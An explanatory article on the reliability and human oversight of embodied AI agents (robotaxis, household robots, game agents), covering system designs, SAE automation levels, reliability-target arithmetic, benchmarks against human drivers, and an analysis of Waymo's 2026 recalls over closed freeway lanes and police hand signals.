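# Reliability and human oversight of AI agents that drive, operate robots and play in simulated worlds

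## What these agents are and what it means to oversee them

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives a physical or simulated world and acts in it through a body, a vehicle or a game character. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but household robots that fold laundry and programs that play three-dimensional video games from the picture on the screen also qualify. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), an overview of Meta's research in the field, defines these agents by autonomy as well as form. It excludes web-based agents with no visible form, as well as robots and drones that follow a fixed program or a distant operator's commands. It includes smart glasses. These pose a milder problem than cars do, because bad advice has no effect until the wearer acts on it, while a wrong steering command moves the car before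 anyone can read it.

Oversight means the arrangements people use to keep such an agent's behaviour acceptable. They include who watches the agent, who can stop it, who responds when it gets stuck, and who studies the record afterwards. Which arrangements are possible depends on how the agent works.

### The loop of sensing, interpreting, planning and acting

Every embodied agent repeats the same cycle. Sensors collect data, software interprets the data and chooses an action, and motors or key presses carry it out. The action changes the world, and the sensors collect new data. Roboticists call this cycle "sense, plan, act", counting interpretation as part of sensing.

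Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its software in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and gives the example of a robotaxi that comes upon a burning vehicle. The car senses the scene with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lanes may be geometrically clear, but a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, identifies the fire. The planning software can then choose another route or a turn, which the car carries out by steering and braking. If the software had relied on the geometry alone, the car might have carried out a bad plan without any error in steering or braking.

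A household robot goes through the same stages when someone tells it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Its cameras and joint sensors record the scene and the position of its arms, the software locates the appliance and picks a next step, and the arms move. *π0.7* (2026), in which the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced its model of that name, reports on this task. Given only the one-line instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, in effect doing the planning and leaving the rest to the model.

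A game-playing agent might be given the instruction "Go to the campfire". *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, which has the same inputs and outputs as a human player. It receives video frames, sends keyboard and mouse actions, and gets no hidden data about the state of the game. To follow the instruction, it has to find the fire in the picture, choose a direction and press the keys. The next frame shows whether the character has moved closer.

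Because each action changes the next observation, errors can compound. If a gripper nudges a cup, its next action has to account for the cup's new position, which may not appear in its training data.

### Three designs

The older way to build the loop is a pipeline of separate modules. One program detects pedestrians, another tracks cars, and another reads traffic lights. A planner uses their results to choose a path, and a controller turns the wheel to follow it. Engineers can test each module alone and trace an error to the module that caused it. But they must decide in advance which facts each module passes on, so a planner that receives only lanes and boxes around objects gets no information about a fire. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this approach as typical of the industry's early days and impossible to maintain at scale.

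Waymo's present system keeps some of the pipeline's readable results inside a much larger learned model. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes that need slower reasoning. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI, the newsletter that published *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that the fast half is useful when an object appears from behind a parked car and milliseconds matter. Both halves feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, the paths the car could follow. The parts exchange explicit objects and road features as well as learned numerical codes. This explicit information allows a separate validation layer to check every proposed trajectory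 against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

Waymo calls that layer independent, but in its 2025 account the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the encoders missed a pedestrian, that pedestrian might be missing from both the plan and the check. Neither post makes clear how much the two overlap.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces the chain of modules with one neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction to motor commands. Developers start from a vision-language model and continue its training on recordings of robots at work. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, the technical paper on Physical Intelligence's model, describe a network of about 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of them sit in the vision-language part, and a smaller "action expert" of 860 million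 reads that part's internal state and generates the motion. Training raises, approximately, the probability that the network gives to the actions in the recordings:

π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)

Here *o* stands for recent camera images and joint positions, *C* for the prompt, *θ* for the model's parameters, and *a* for the motor commands for the next *H* steps. The model outputs these commands all at once as a short sequence called an action chunk.

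Chunks matter to anyone supervising the robot because they determine how often the model observes the scene. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer chunk. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so each observation determines 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of motion. Computing a chunk also takes time, and Ai and colleagues trained the model to tolerate delays of up to 240 milliseconds. If the robot executes 25 steps and the delay is 240 milliseconds, a hand that enters the workspace just after an observation might not affect the motion for about 0.7 seconds, unless another mechanism stops the arm.

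SIMA 2 is also a VLA, though it acts only inside games. The SIMA Team fine-tuned a small Gemini model on mostly human gameplay, mixing in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model kept its ability to converse and reason. The model writes structured text, which conventional code translates into mouse movements, clicks and presses of 96 keys. NVIDIA, the chip company, offers Alpamayo 2 Super, an open VLA for road vehicles with 34 billion parameters, which outputs a future trajectory and written reasons for it. NVIDIA presents it as a tool for developers and as a teacher model from which they can derive compact models that run inside the car. The written reasons can help an engineer work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action, but they are a separate output from the trajectory, and the two could disagree. NVIDIA suggests that evaluators compare the trajectory's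 shape with the manoeuvre the model names, such as yielding or changing lanes.

Another design splits the work by timescale. A language model plans in words, over seconds and minutes, and a separate controller adjusts the body's movement many times a second. Google DeepMind released a pair of such models in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which breaks an instruction into steps and tracks progress, and a VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, which turns the steps into movement. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, connect the same planner to other controllers: the built-in navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and a human who controls a robot remotely.

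The planner can give instructions in forms other than plain sentences. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot that has to put all the food on a plate when a banana lies near a yellow toy duck. To avoid confusing the two, the planning model gives the banana's coordinates in the image, then a path for the arm, then the command to drop the banana.

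This design depends on the planner's ability to tell when a step has succeeded. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 put video frames into the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time, more often than the competing models they tried. Some of its errors were presumably only one band off. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, though that is a long time when pouring.

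Actual systems mix these designs. π0.7 can take instructions from a person or from a planning model that names the next step, while an image generator supplies a picture of the desired result and refreshes it at least every four seconds. The designs still differ in what a supervisor can see before the motors move. A pipeline shows objects and paths, a planner shows steps in ordinary language, and a bare VLA shows little between the camera image and the motion. Where the models run also matters. Physical Intelligence opened a trial service in October 2026 that runs its models in the cloud for customers' robots, so the control loop depends on a network connection, whereas Google DeepMind offers a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself.

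### Reliability and safety

Reliability means doing the task correctly and repeatedly under stated conditions. These operating conditions are the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which someone has approved the agent. In driving, they are called the "operational design domain". Engineers usually express reliability as a rate, such as completed deliveries per hundred attempts or miles between crashes. One good demonstration is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and a success rate measured in a tidy laboratory kitchen does not apply to a cluttered one.

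Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks because the agent must succeed repeatedly. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent and final, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Parada describes robot tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. By this formula, a task with 300 decisions succeeds about 74% of the time if each decision is 99.9% reliable, and about 5% of the time if each is 99% reliable. Real agents can do better because many errors are recoverable. For example, an agent that detects a failed grasp can try again. They can also do worse when one cause, such as a dirty lens, spoils many decisions at once.

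The conditions an agent works in are hard to keep constant. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, an agenda that grew out of a research meeting, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) trace unreliability to imperfect perception, unpredictable people, open-ended environments and unexpected interactions among an agent's own components. They conclude that no single certificate can establish reliability and that testing has to continue throughout the agent's working life. That follows if conditions keep departing from those of the test, as they do on a public road, but the argument is weaker for a robot in a fenced cell.

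Safety, unlike reliability, is the absence of unreasonable risk of harm, which is also the test that Waymo says new driving software must pass before release. A robot arm that completes its task every time is reliable, but it is dangerous if it sweeps through a spot where a colleague may be standing. A robot that never moves is safe but does nothing useful. Measures that improve one property can reduce the other. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes only when the area is clear. In a busy kitchen, such a robot might seldom finish a task.

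The trade-off differs among the three kinds of agent. Many robots can stop where they stand at little risk, although one holding a pan of hot oil cannot. A car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard. For a game agent, the harm is usually lost progress, so its developers mainly have to worry about reliability.

### Four forms of oversight

Approving each act in advance gives a person the most control, but it only works for acts that are large and slow enough. Nobody can approve 50 motor commands a second, or even a new chunk of commands every third of a second. A person can approve "open the fridge door" before the arm moves, but only if the system outputs its steps in words. That approval doesn't cover how the arm will grip the handle.

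In the second form of oversight, the agent acts without asking permission first, while a person watches and can intervene, meaning change, correct or stop what it is doing. A safety driver, who sits in a vehicle under test and takes over when necessary, oversees in this way. The person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and act in the time the situation allows, and has to stay attentive through long stretches when nothing happens.

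A person who only answers when asked is free to do other work and may be able to serve several agents. The remote staff who advise robotaxis are an example. But the agent must notice trouble itself, and it will not ask for help when it is confidently wrong. Google DeepMind has begun to measure the ability to notice trouble. Parada introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a planning model can predict that a task is impossible and request human intervention when uncertain.

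Reviewing an agent's behaviour afterwards cannot prevent an incident, but it can cover far more behaviour than any live observer could. Waymo runs an automated "Critic" over the millions of miles that its cars drive each week, and its engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. The company argues that without a strong Critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". According to Waymo's earlier post, however, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model represents a situation badly, the Critic could miss the driving software's mistake for the same reason that the software made it, which is a good reason to keep crash reports and riders' complaints as separate sources of evidence.

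Most working arrangements combine several of these forms of oversight. A home robot might need approval for anything involving the stove, ask a person when it cannot identify an object, and log everything else.

### SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4

The common vocabulary for road vehicles comes from J3016, a standard published by the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International. It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere and in all conditions that a human driver could manage). Levels 2 to 4 matter most for oversight, and they differ mainly in who must watch and who must act.

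| Level | Who must watch the road | Who must act when the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time, although the system steers and controls speed | The driver, immediately and perhaps without any warning |
| 3 | The system; the driver may look away but must stay ready to take over | The driver, when the system requests it |
| 4 | The system | The system, which must bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state |

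The stopped state at Level 4 is called the "minimal risk condition". Systems at Levels 3 and 4 are automated driving systems (ADS), which do all of the driving within their operating conditions. Level 2 is driver assistance, however capable it looks, because the person is still responsible for noticing what the system misses. In the terms above, the person at Level 2 watches and can intervene, while the person at Level 3 responds when asked. The Level 3 role is awkward because the driver may be reading and then have to understand a traffic situation and take control within seconds.

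A level describes how duties are divided between the driver and the system, not how well either performs them. A poor Level 4 system can crash more often than an attentive driver with a good Level 2 system. Levels also apply to individual features, so one car can offer Level 2 on city streets and Level 3 in motorway traffic jams.

It is disputed whether experience at one level prepares a system for the next. Waymo, which operates at Level 4, calls the gradual improvement of a Level 2 product into full autonomy "a false summit", arguing that human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over the situations that a driverless car must handle alone. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible because a driver who brakes early removes the evidence of what the system would have done. Developers can recover part of that evidence by simulating the seconds after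 the driver took over.

Robots and game agents have no equally established scale, but the same two questions apply. A person who coaches a household robot through a recipe, ready to stop it, has roughly the duties of a Level 2 driver. A game agent left running overnight has nobody watching it, like a car at Level 4, but it often has no equivalent of the car's ability to pull over.

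## Setting a reliability target for a vehicle, a robot and a game agent

A reliability target is the highest rate of a particular failure that the people responsible will accept under stated operating conditions. Most agents need several targets because some failures do more harm than others. It is a nuisance if a household robot drops one sock in fifty, but unacceptable if it leaves a gas burner on after one meal in fifty.

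Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to it, and its "controllability", roughly the chance that someone can still avoid the harm. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that controllability is hard to rate when nobody is driving, and that the standard does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks from separate hazards. For embodied agents, it helps to ask instead how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how often the agent is exposed to the situation, how much time anyone has to intervene, and who bears the risk.

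The table answers these questions for four settings. The entries for robots and games are assumptions about typical cases.

| Setting | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Exposure | Time to intervene | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | Death | No | Millions of miles a week across a large fleet | Often under two seconds | Passengers and other road users, who never agreed to it |
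| Industrial robot | Crushed limb or death; spoiled parts | Not the injury; the parts, at a cost | The same motion thousands of times a shift | A fraction of a second beside a fast arm | Trained workers and their employer |
| Household robot | Burns, fire, broken belongings | A spill, yes; a fire, no | Dozens of varied tasks a day | Seconds if someone is watching a slow arm; none if the home is empty | Residents and visitors, including children |
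| Game agent | Lost progress or items | Usually, from a saved game | Long sessions, often in many copies | Unlimited if the game pauses; very short in a live match | The player or developer; other players online |

Some of these quantities are easier to change than the agent's failure rate. A factory can put a fence around an arm and cut the power when the gate opens, which nearly eliminates workers' exposure without improving the model. A household robot has to share the room with people, but its maker can slow the arm or keep it away from the stove. A developer who saves a game every ten minutes limits the loss from any one mistake to ten minutes of play, unless reloading can't undo the mistake, as when the agent gives away an item in a shared online world.

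### The time budget

Suppose a person needs two seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and begin to act. A car at 35 mph travels 31 m in that time. Firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about another 17 m, so the person cannot stop the car before it reaches anything that appears less than about 49 m ahead. A robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s covers 0.5 m in the same two seconds. That is enough to hit someone standing next to it, though a person who sees it coming can probably step back. A paused game does not advance, so its supervisor can take as long as necessary.

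The delay between a car and its remote staff grows with distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 35 mph, the car moves 2.3 m or 3.9 m in that time. These distances are small beside the 31 m it covers while a person reacts, although the median doesn't show how long the worst delays are. A target for avoiding collisions should not count on these staff, because they respond only when the car requests help.

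The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission applied a similar principle in their 2022 proposals for British law. They recommended that a feature count as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The person in the driving seat may have to respond to a clear and timely request to take over, but the car must still reduce the risk of a crash if they don't. The commissions did not require perfection and were willing to exclude events as unlikely as a meteor strike.

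### Exposure and compounding

Waymo reported in February 2026 that its 3,000 vehicles were driving over four million miles a week. A fault that occurs once per million miles would occur about four times a week in that fleet, or more than 200 times a year. An average car in the fleet covers about 1,300 miles a week and would have the fault once in 14 years, so someone who judged the system from one car would probably think it had no faults.

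Whether the target should limit the rate of incidents or their total number depends on its purpose. Waymo argues on its safety data page for comparing crashes per mile, since a growing fleet will have more crashes even if each mile becomes safer. The rate is the right measure for comparing the fleet with human drivers, whose miles it may be replacing. But an operator also has to deal with each incident, and if it can tolerate only a fixed number a year, doubling the mileage halves the acceptable rate. Software faults can also affect many vehicles at once. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that stopped when a concert overloaded the mobile phone network. An average rate per mile would not distinguish one car stopping on each of fifty days from fifty cars stopping at once.

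For a robot or a game agent, the natural unit is often the task. By the formula *p*ⁿ, an agent that succeeds at 98% of steps completes only 36% of 50-step tasks (0.98⁵⁰). To complete 95% of them, it must succeed at about 99.9% of steps (0.95^(1/50)). Its failure rate per step must therefore fall from 2% to 0.1%, a twentyfold reduction.

Recovering from failed steps is an easier way to make the task reliable. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten failed steps, only 0.2% of steps fail for good and the task succeeds about 90% of the time. The agent can pick up a dropped spoon and try again, but it can't repair a dropped egg, so the developer has to sort the steps by whether the agent can repeat them. The calculation also leaves out failures that don't belong to any single step, such as setting the wrong priority among competing goals, which Zheng and colleagues mention. Engineers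 therefore need a target for the whole task as well as the useful targets for individual steps.

### The risk that remains after someone intervenes

A failure does no harm if someone or something catches it and responds correctly in time. A simple model of the failures that get through is:

residual failure rate = failure rate × (1 − chance of detection × chance of correct intervention)

The last term is the chance of a correct response to a detected failure. Suppose that an agent has one fault per 1,000 hours, that its monitor detects 90% of faults, and that a person handles 80% of the detected ones correctly. Together they handle 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of faults, which leaves 0.28 per 1,000 hours. The monitor missed 0.10 of these and the person mishandled 0.18. Perfecting the response would reduce the total to 0.10, compared with 0.20 for perfecting the monitor, so this team should work on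 the response first.

The same model can turn a tolerable amount of harm into a reliability target. A company might have 10,000 household robots that each work two hours a day, or 7.3 million hours a year altogether. It will accept at most one serious burn a year from a robot that loses track of a hot pan, and it estimates that one in a hundred uncaught faults of this kind burns someone. It can then allow 100 uncaught faults a year. If monitoring and intervention really catch 72% of faults, the robots can lose track of a pan at most about once every 20,000 hours. In homes where nobody is present to intervene, the limit is once every 73,000 hours. At one fault per 1,000 hours, the company would have at least 20 times as many uncaught faults as it can allow.

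This calculation uses all five quantities. Severity, permanence and the people at risk determine how many burns the company will accept. The hours measure exposure, and the time available largely determines the chance that a person will intervene correctly. The company should measure that chance at the robot's working speed, because a person who does well in a slow rehearsal may be too late in practice.

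The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that both percentages apply equally to every fault. Suppose that low sun blinds a car's camera and a child disappears from the image. The car plans a path through the child, a monitor that uses the same image detects no fault, and a remote person watching the video sees an empty road. The chance that either the monitor or the person catches this fault is close to zero, however well they did in tests.

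If engineers measured the 90% and the 80% on faults with good images, but one fault in five on the road comes from a bad image, the share of faults caught falls from 72% to 58%, and the residual rate rises from 0.28 to 0.42 per 1,000 hours. A second person watching the same video would not help catch the bad-image faults. It is safer to estimate the rate of these shared faults separately, add it to the residual in full, and reduce it with a source of information that can fail differently, such as radar, a contact sensor or a person looking directly at the robot.

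The errors a monitor can catch also depend on where in the software it gets its data. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed an articulated bus and drove into its rear half. The car had detected the rear half, but its tracking software had discarded it in favour of the front. A monitor using the tracker's output would have repeated the mistake, while one using the original detections might have caught it.

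### Which driver to compare with

Someone has to justify the number of burns that the company in the household example would tolerate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the options under ISO 21448, a companion standard that covers hazards from a design's limits and from gaps in its specification. A developer can compare the risk with accident statistics, show that the system reduces risk overall, match the criteria for a comparable established system, or keep reducing the risk until further measures are no longer feasible. Robot makers will often have to use the last two, because nobody records injuries per thousand meals cooked the way road accidents are recorded. Driving systems are usually compared with human drivers, but there is disagreement about which drivers to use.

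The average driver is the easiest standard to measure. Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and reports 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for the human benchmark. The human figures come from police records, which Waymo adjusts to reflect where in each city its cars drive. For the any-injury rate, it also adjusts for crashes that people never report. The human figures exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped beforehand. The difference is too large for modest errors in the benchmark to reverse it, but it applies only to those roads.

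The human average also depends heavily on place. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A system that crashed at the San Francisco rate in Phoenix would have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as the human drivers there. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles tie the criteria for acceptable risk to the system's operating conditions, while UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses human performance as a baseline without tying it to those conditions.

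A more serious objection is that an average can improve while some people end up worse off. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people had died each year, 20 of them on foot, the new total would be 50, with 40 on foot. Waymo's record shows no such transfer of risk. The company reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. Still, people outside the car have a particular claim to their own target. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, and on those miles almost all the risk of injury falls on others.

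The second candidate is a careful, attentive driver. The British government proposed this standard in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, arguing that it is higher than the average because the average includes drunk, distracted or careless drivers. Responding to an earlier call for evidence, critics said it is still too low for machines that do not get tired. Industry respondents said nobody has defined a higher standard or can measure one. The government also expects a higher standard to delay deployment and therefore any reduction in casualties. That argument depends on the vehicles being safer than the drivers they replace, a claim the consultation supports mainly with results from one American company.

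The industry's complaint about measurement also applies to the careful driver standard. The British consultation found no clear definition, so it turned to behaviours that an examiner can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete reference, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a study design in which expert assessors rate people's driving so researchers can find the ranges that count as competent. Covering many scenarios and Europe's different driving cultures would take far more of this work.

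*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that existing mathematical models of a careful driver follow fixed rules and handle encounters with only one to three other road users. It proposes learning the benchmark from large amounts of human driving data. A learned benchmark could cover busier scenes, but a model trained on ordinary drivers will also reproduce their lapses unless someone first selects the careful drivers.

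UN rules adopted in June 2026 also require an automated system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed guidance text that would let manufacturers choose and explain their own method, with no method presumed better. Two companies could then meet the same requirement with different numbers, so a target is hard to judge unless the company publishes its method.

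A third position judges the vehicle by its conduct. The law commissions considered a standard based on a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions a goal of zero losses for which the vehicle is to blame. Koopman and Widen go further and object to foreseeable rule-breaking even when nobody gets hurt. Their example is a driving system that was recalled because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They argue that people would probably regard a machine that breaks the law by design as an unreasonable risk, even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

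A rule against all lawbreaking would sometimes make a car obstruct emergency vehicles. The car may have to mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, and a legal stop in a traffic lane can block a fire engine. Developers therefore have to write down the permitted exceptions in advance. Following the rules is also not enough, because a car can follow every one and still fail to avoid another driver's mistake that an attentive person would have anticipated.

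The three benchmarks work better together than as alternatives. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy all at once, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already aims for both driving at least as safe as a careful and competent person's and safer roads overall. The careful-driver benchmark is most useful before release, when developers can compare the software's response to a simulated hazard with a careful driver's. Comparing crash rates with the average driver's becomes informative only after many miles. Rules of conduct are useful throughout, because a single deliberate rolling stop is enough to show that the software breaks one.

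## How driving agents fail on public roads

A robotaxi that enters a closed lane may have failed to recognise the cones, recognised them but given priority to something else, or lost track of them after a lorry blocked its view. These faults look alike to a bystander, but engineers repair them differently, so it helps to sort failures by mechanism.

The best public evidence in the United States comes from recall filings. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and provide a chronology and a remedy. Robotaxi recalls do not usually require a workshop visit. Waymo, which owns its whole fleet, corrects defects by installing new software or restricting where and when the cars drive.

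All the road cases below involve Waymo, which the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes as the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis. Its competitors have problems too. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin.

The table lists four recalls from 2026. The May and June entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), both of which Waymo wrote. The November entries rely on two news accounts, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

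| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | 6 May | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for possibly impassable water on faster roads | Restricted operation from 20 April; permanent remedy still in development at filing |
| 26E035 | 17 June | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed | New software, 16 to 29 June |
| 26E086 | 19 November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving; permanent remedy still in development on 30 November |
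| 26E087 | 19 November | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had signalled a stop | New software, mid-September to 6 November |

Waymo left the cause blank in the May and June filings. Outsiders therefore have to infer it from the company's descriptions of the defect and the remedy, which sometimes fit more than one explanation.

### Losing track of a command

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the company's description, recounted in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, the car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to, and cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove into it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

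A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May probably describes the same collision, although the public version withholds the day. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the collision happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m. An officer had directed the other car into the intersection. Waymo recorded a speed of 8 mph, damage to both vehicles and no reported injuries, and said its car was within its operating conditions.

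In the May report, Waymo wrote that its car stopped and proceeded after the cross traffic cleared, but did not mention that an officer had told the car to stop. If the two accounts concern the same collision, a reader of that report would have taken it for an ordinary misjudgement at a junction, and the cause appeared only in the recall filing six months later.

TecnoAndroid reasonably concludes that the system kept no memory of the officer's gesture, but the published description also fits a car that stored the gesture and had a rule allowing an empty junction to override it. In either case, the car acted as if the order ended when the officer was no longer in view.

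A human driver knows that an order to stop lasts until somebody withdraws it. Engineers can give a car the same rule by storing a value, *H*, that records whether it is under an order to wait:

- *H* becomes 1 when the car sees a signal to stop.
- *H* becomes 0 when it sees a signal to go.
- Otherwise *H* keeps its previous value.

With this rule, the vehicle keeps waiting when a passing lorry hides the officer. A system that decides only from what it can see at each moment lacks the third line, so it will move as soon as the officer disappears from view and the road looks free. A learned model that takes in a few seconds of video can keep following the order through a short interruption but may lose it during a long one.

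If the officer drives away without signalling the car to go, the stored value will keep it waiting and it will block the junction. The developer has to add other ways to end the wait, such as detecting that the traffic lights have resumed normal control or asking remote staff after 30 seconds. The car also has to work out whether the officer was signalling to it or to the driver in the next lane.

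A useful test would hide a simulated officer for one second, five seconds, twenty seconds and a minute, and record when the car moves. Testing only brief interruptions could miss the fault. Testers should also vary what the car detects while the officer is hidden, because the car in the May collision moved when the junction seemed empty and might have waited if traffic had kept flowing.

Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, more than four months after the collision. TecnoAndroid says the case was published late because NHTSA and Waymo were discussing how the cars should handle manual traffic control. An earlier recall, in December 2025, also involved cars that stopped and then moved off too soon, in that case for school buses, but the two problems may not have the same cause.

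### Missing a closure, or ranking it too low

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In its first documented series of failures at road closures, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. NHTSA's chronology describes these as failures to recognise the signs. An internal Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the fleet's awareness of closures.

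On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard, or both.

A simplified planner illustrates the distinction. Suppose it scores each path by expected harm and takes the one with the lowest score. The numbers here are invented, since Waymo has not explained its scoring in the filing. Staying behind a swerving lorry scores 40. Moving into the next lane scores 100 multiplied by the planner's estimate of the chance that the lane is closed.

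If the car is only 30% sure about the cones, moving over has an expected penalty of 30, which is less than the 40 for staying where it is, so the car enters the closed lane. If it is 90% sure, the expected penalty is 90 and the car stays. But if the developer had set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 40 instead of 100, a car that is 90% sure would still enter, because the expected penalty would be only 36. A low penalty can therefore lead to the same manoeuvre as poor recognition.

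A developer who misdiagnoses the fault may repair the wrong part. Doubling the penalty for entering a closed lane from 100 to 200 does not help if the car is only 15% sure the lane is closed, because the expected penalty is then only 30 and the car still moves over. The higher penalty can also keep a car out of an open lane. If a stack of cones left on the verge makes the car 25% sure of a closure, the expected penalty rises to 50, and the car stays behind the swerving lorry.

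CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo that entered one of these zones in May on the way from San Mateo to San Francisco. He saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. His account doesn't show whether the software had recognised the zone, but it is consistent with Waymo's statement that the cars might drive through such zones "at speed".

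The June remedy addressed both explanations. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects it may already be inside a zone, improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there, and gave remote staff more ability to help. These last measures limit the harm after a car enters a zone, which is sensible because no developer can expect to prevent every entry.

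Remote help may come too late on a freeway, where a car at 65 mph travels 290 m in ten seconds, and the remote operator might give a wrong answer. The help is more useful if the car has already slowed down, which requires it to have detected a problem.

### The return to freeways and the November order

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall filed in November covers eleven more entries into closed lanes, eight of them between 1 October and 6 November. The other three happened on 9 November, after Waymo had narrowed its approved operating conditions on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven entries.

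The recurrence shows that the June remedy was insufficient, though it may have had some effect. Waymo's June filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and mentions other events without counting them. The November recall covers 11 entries in 40 days. The totals are similar, but the fleet had grown, freeway service had reached Austin in September, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. To compare the rates, an outsider would need the number of freeway miles in each period or, better, the number of closures the cars encountered. The November count, as reported in the news, also omits the summer months after the cars returned to freeways.

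The entries were also bunched together, with all 13 spring entries on three days and three of the autumn entries on one day. Because the cars share software, seven entries in a day may be one fault repeated seven times. If the operator detects the first entry quickly, it can route the rest of the fleet away from that stretch of road.

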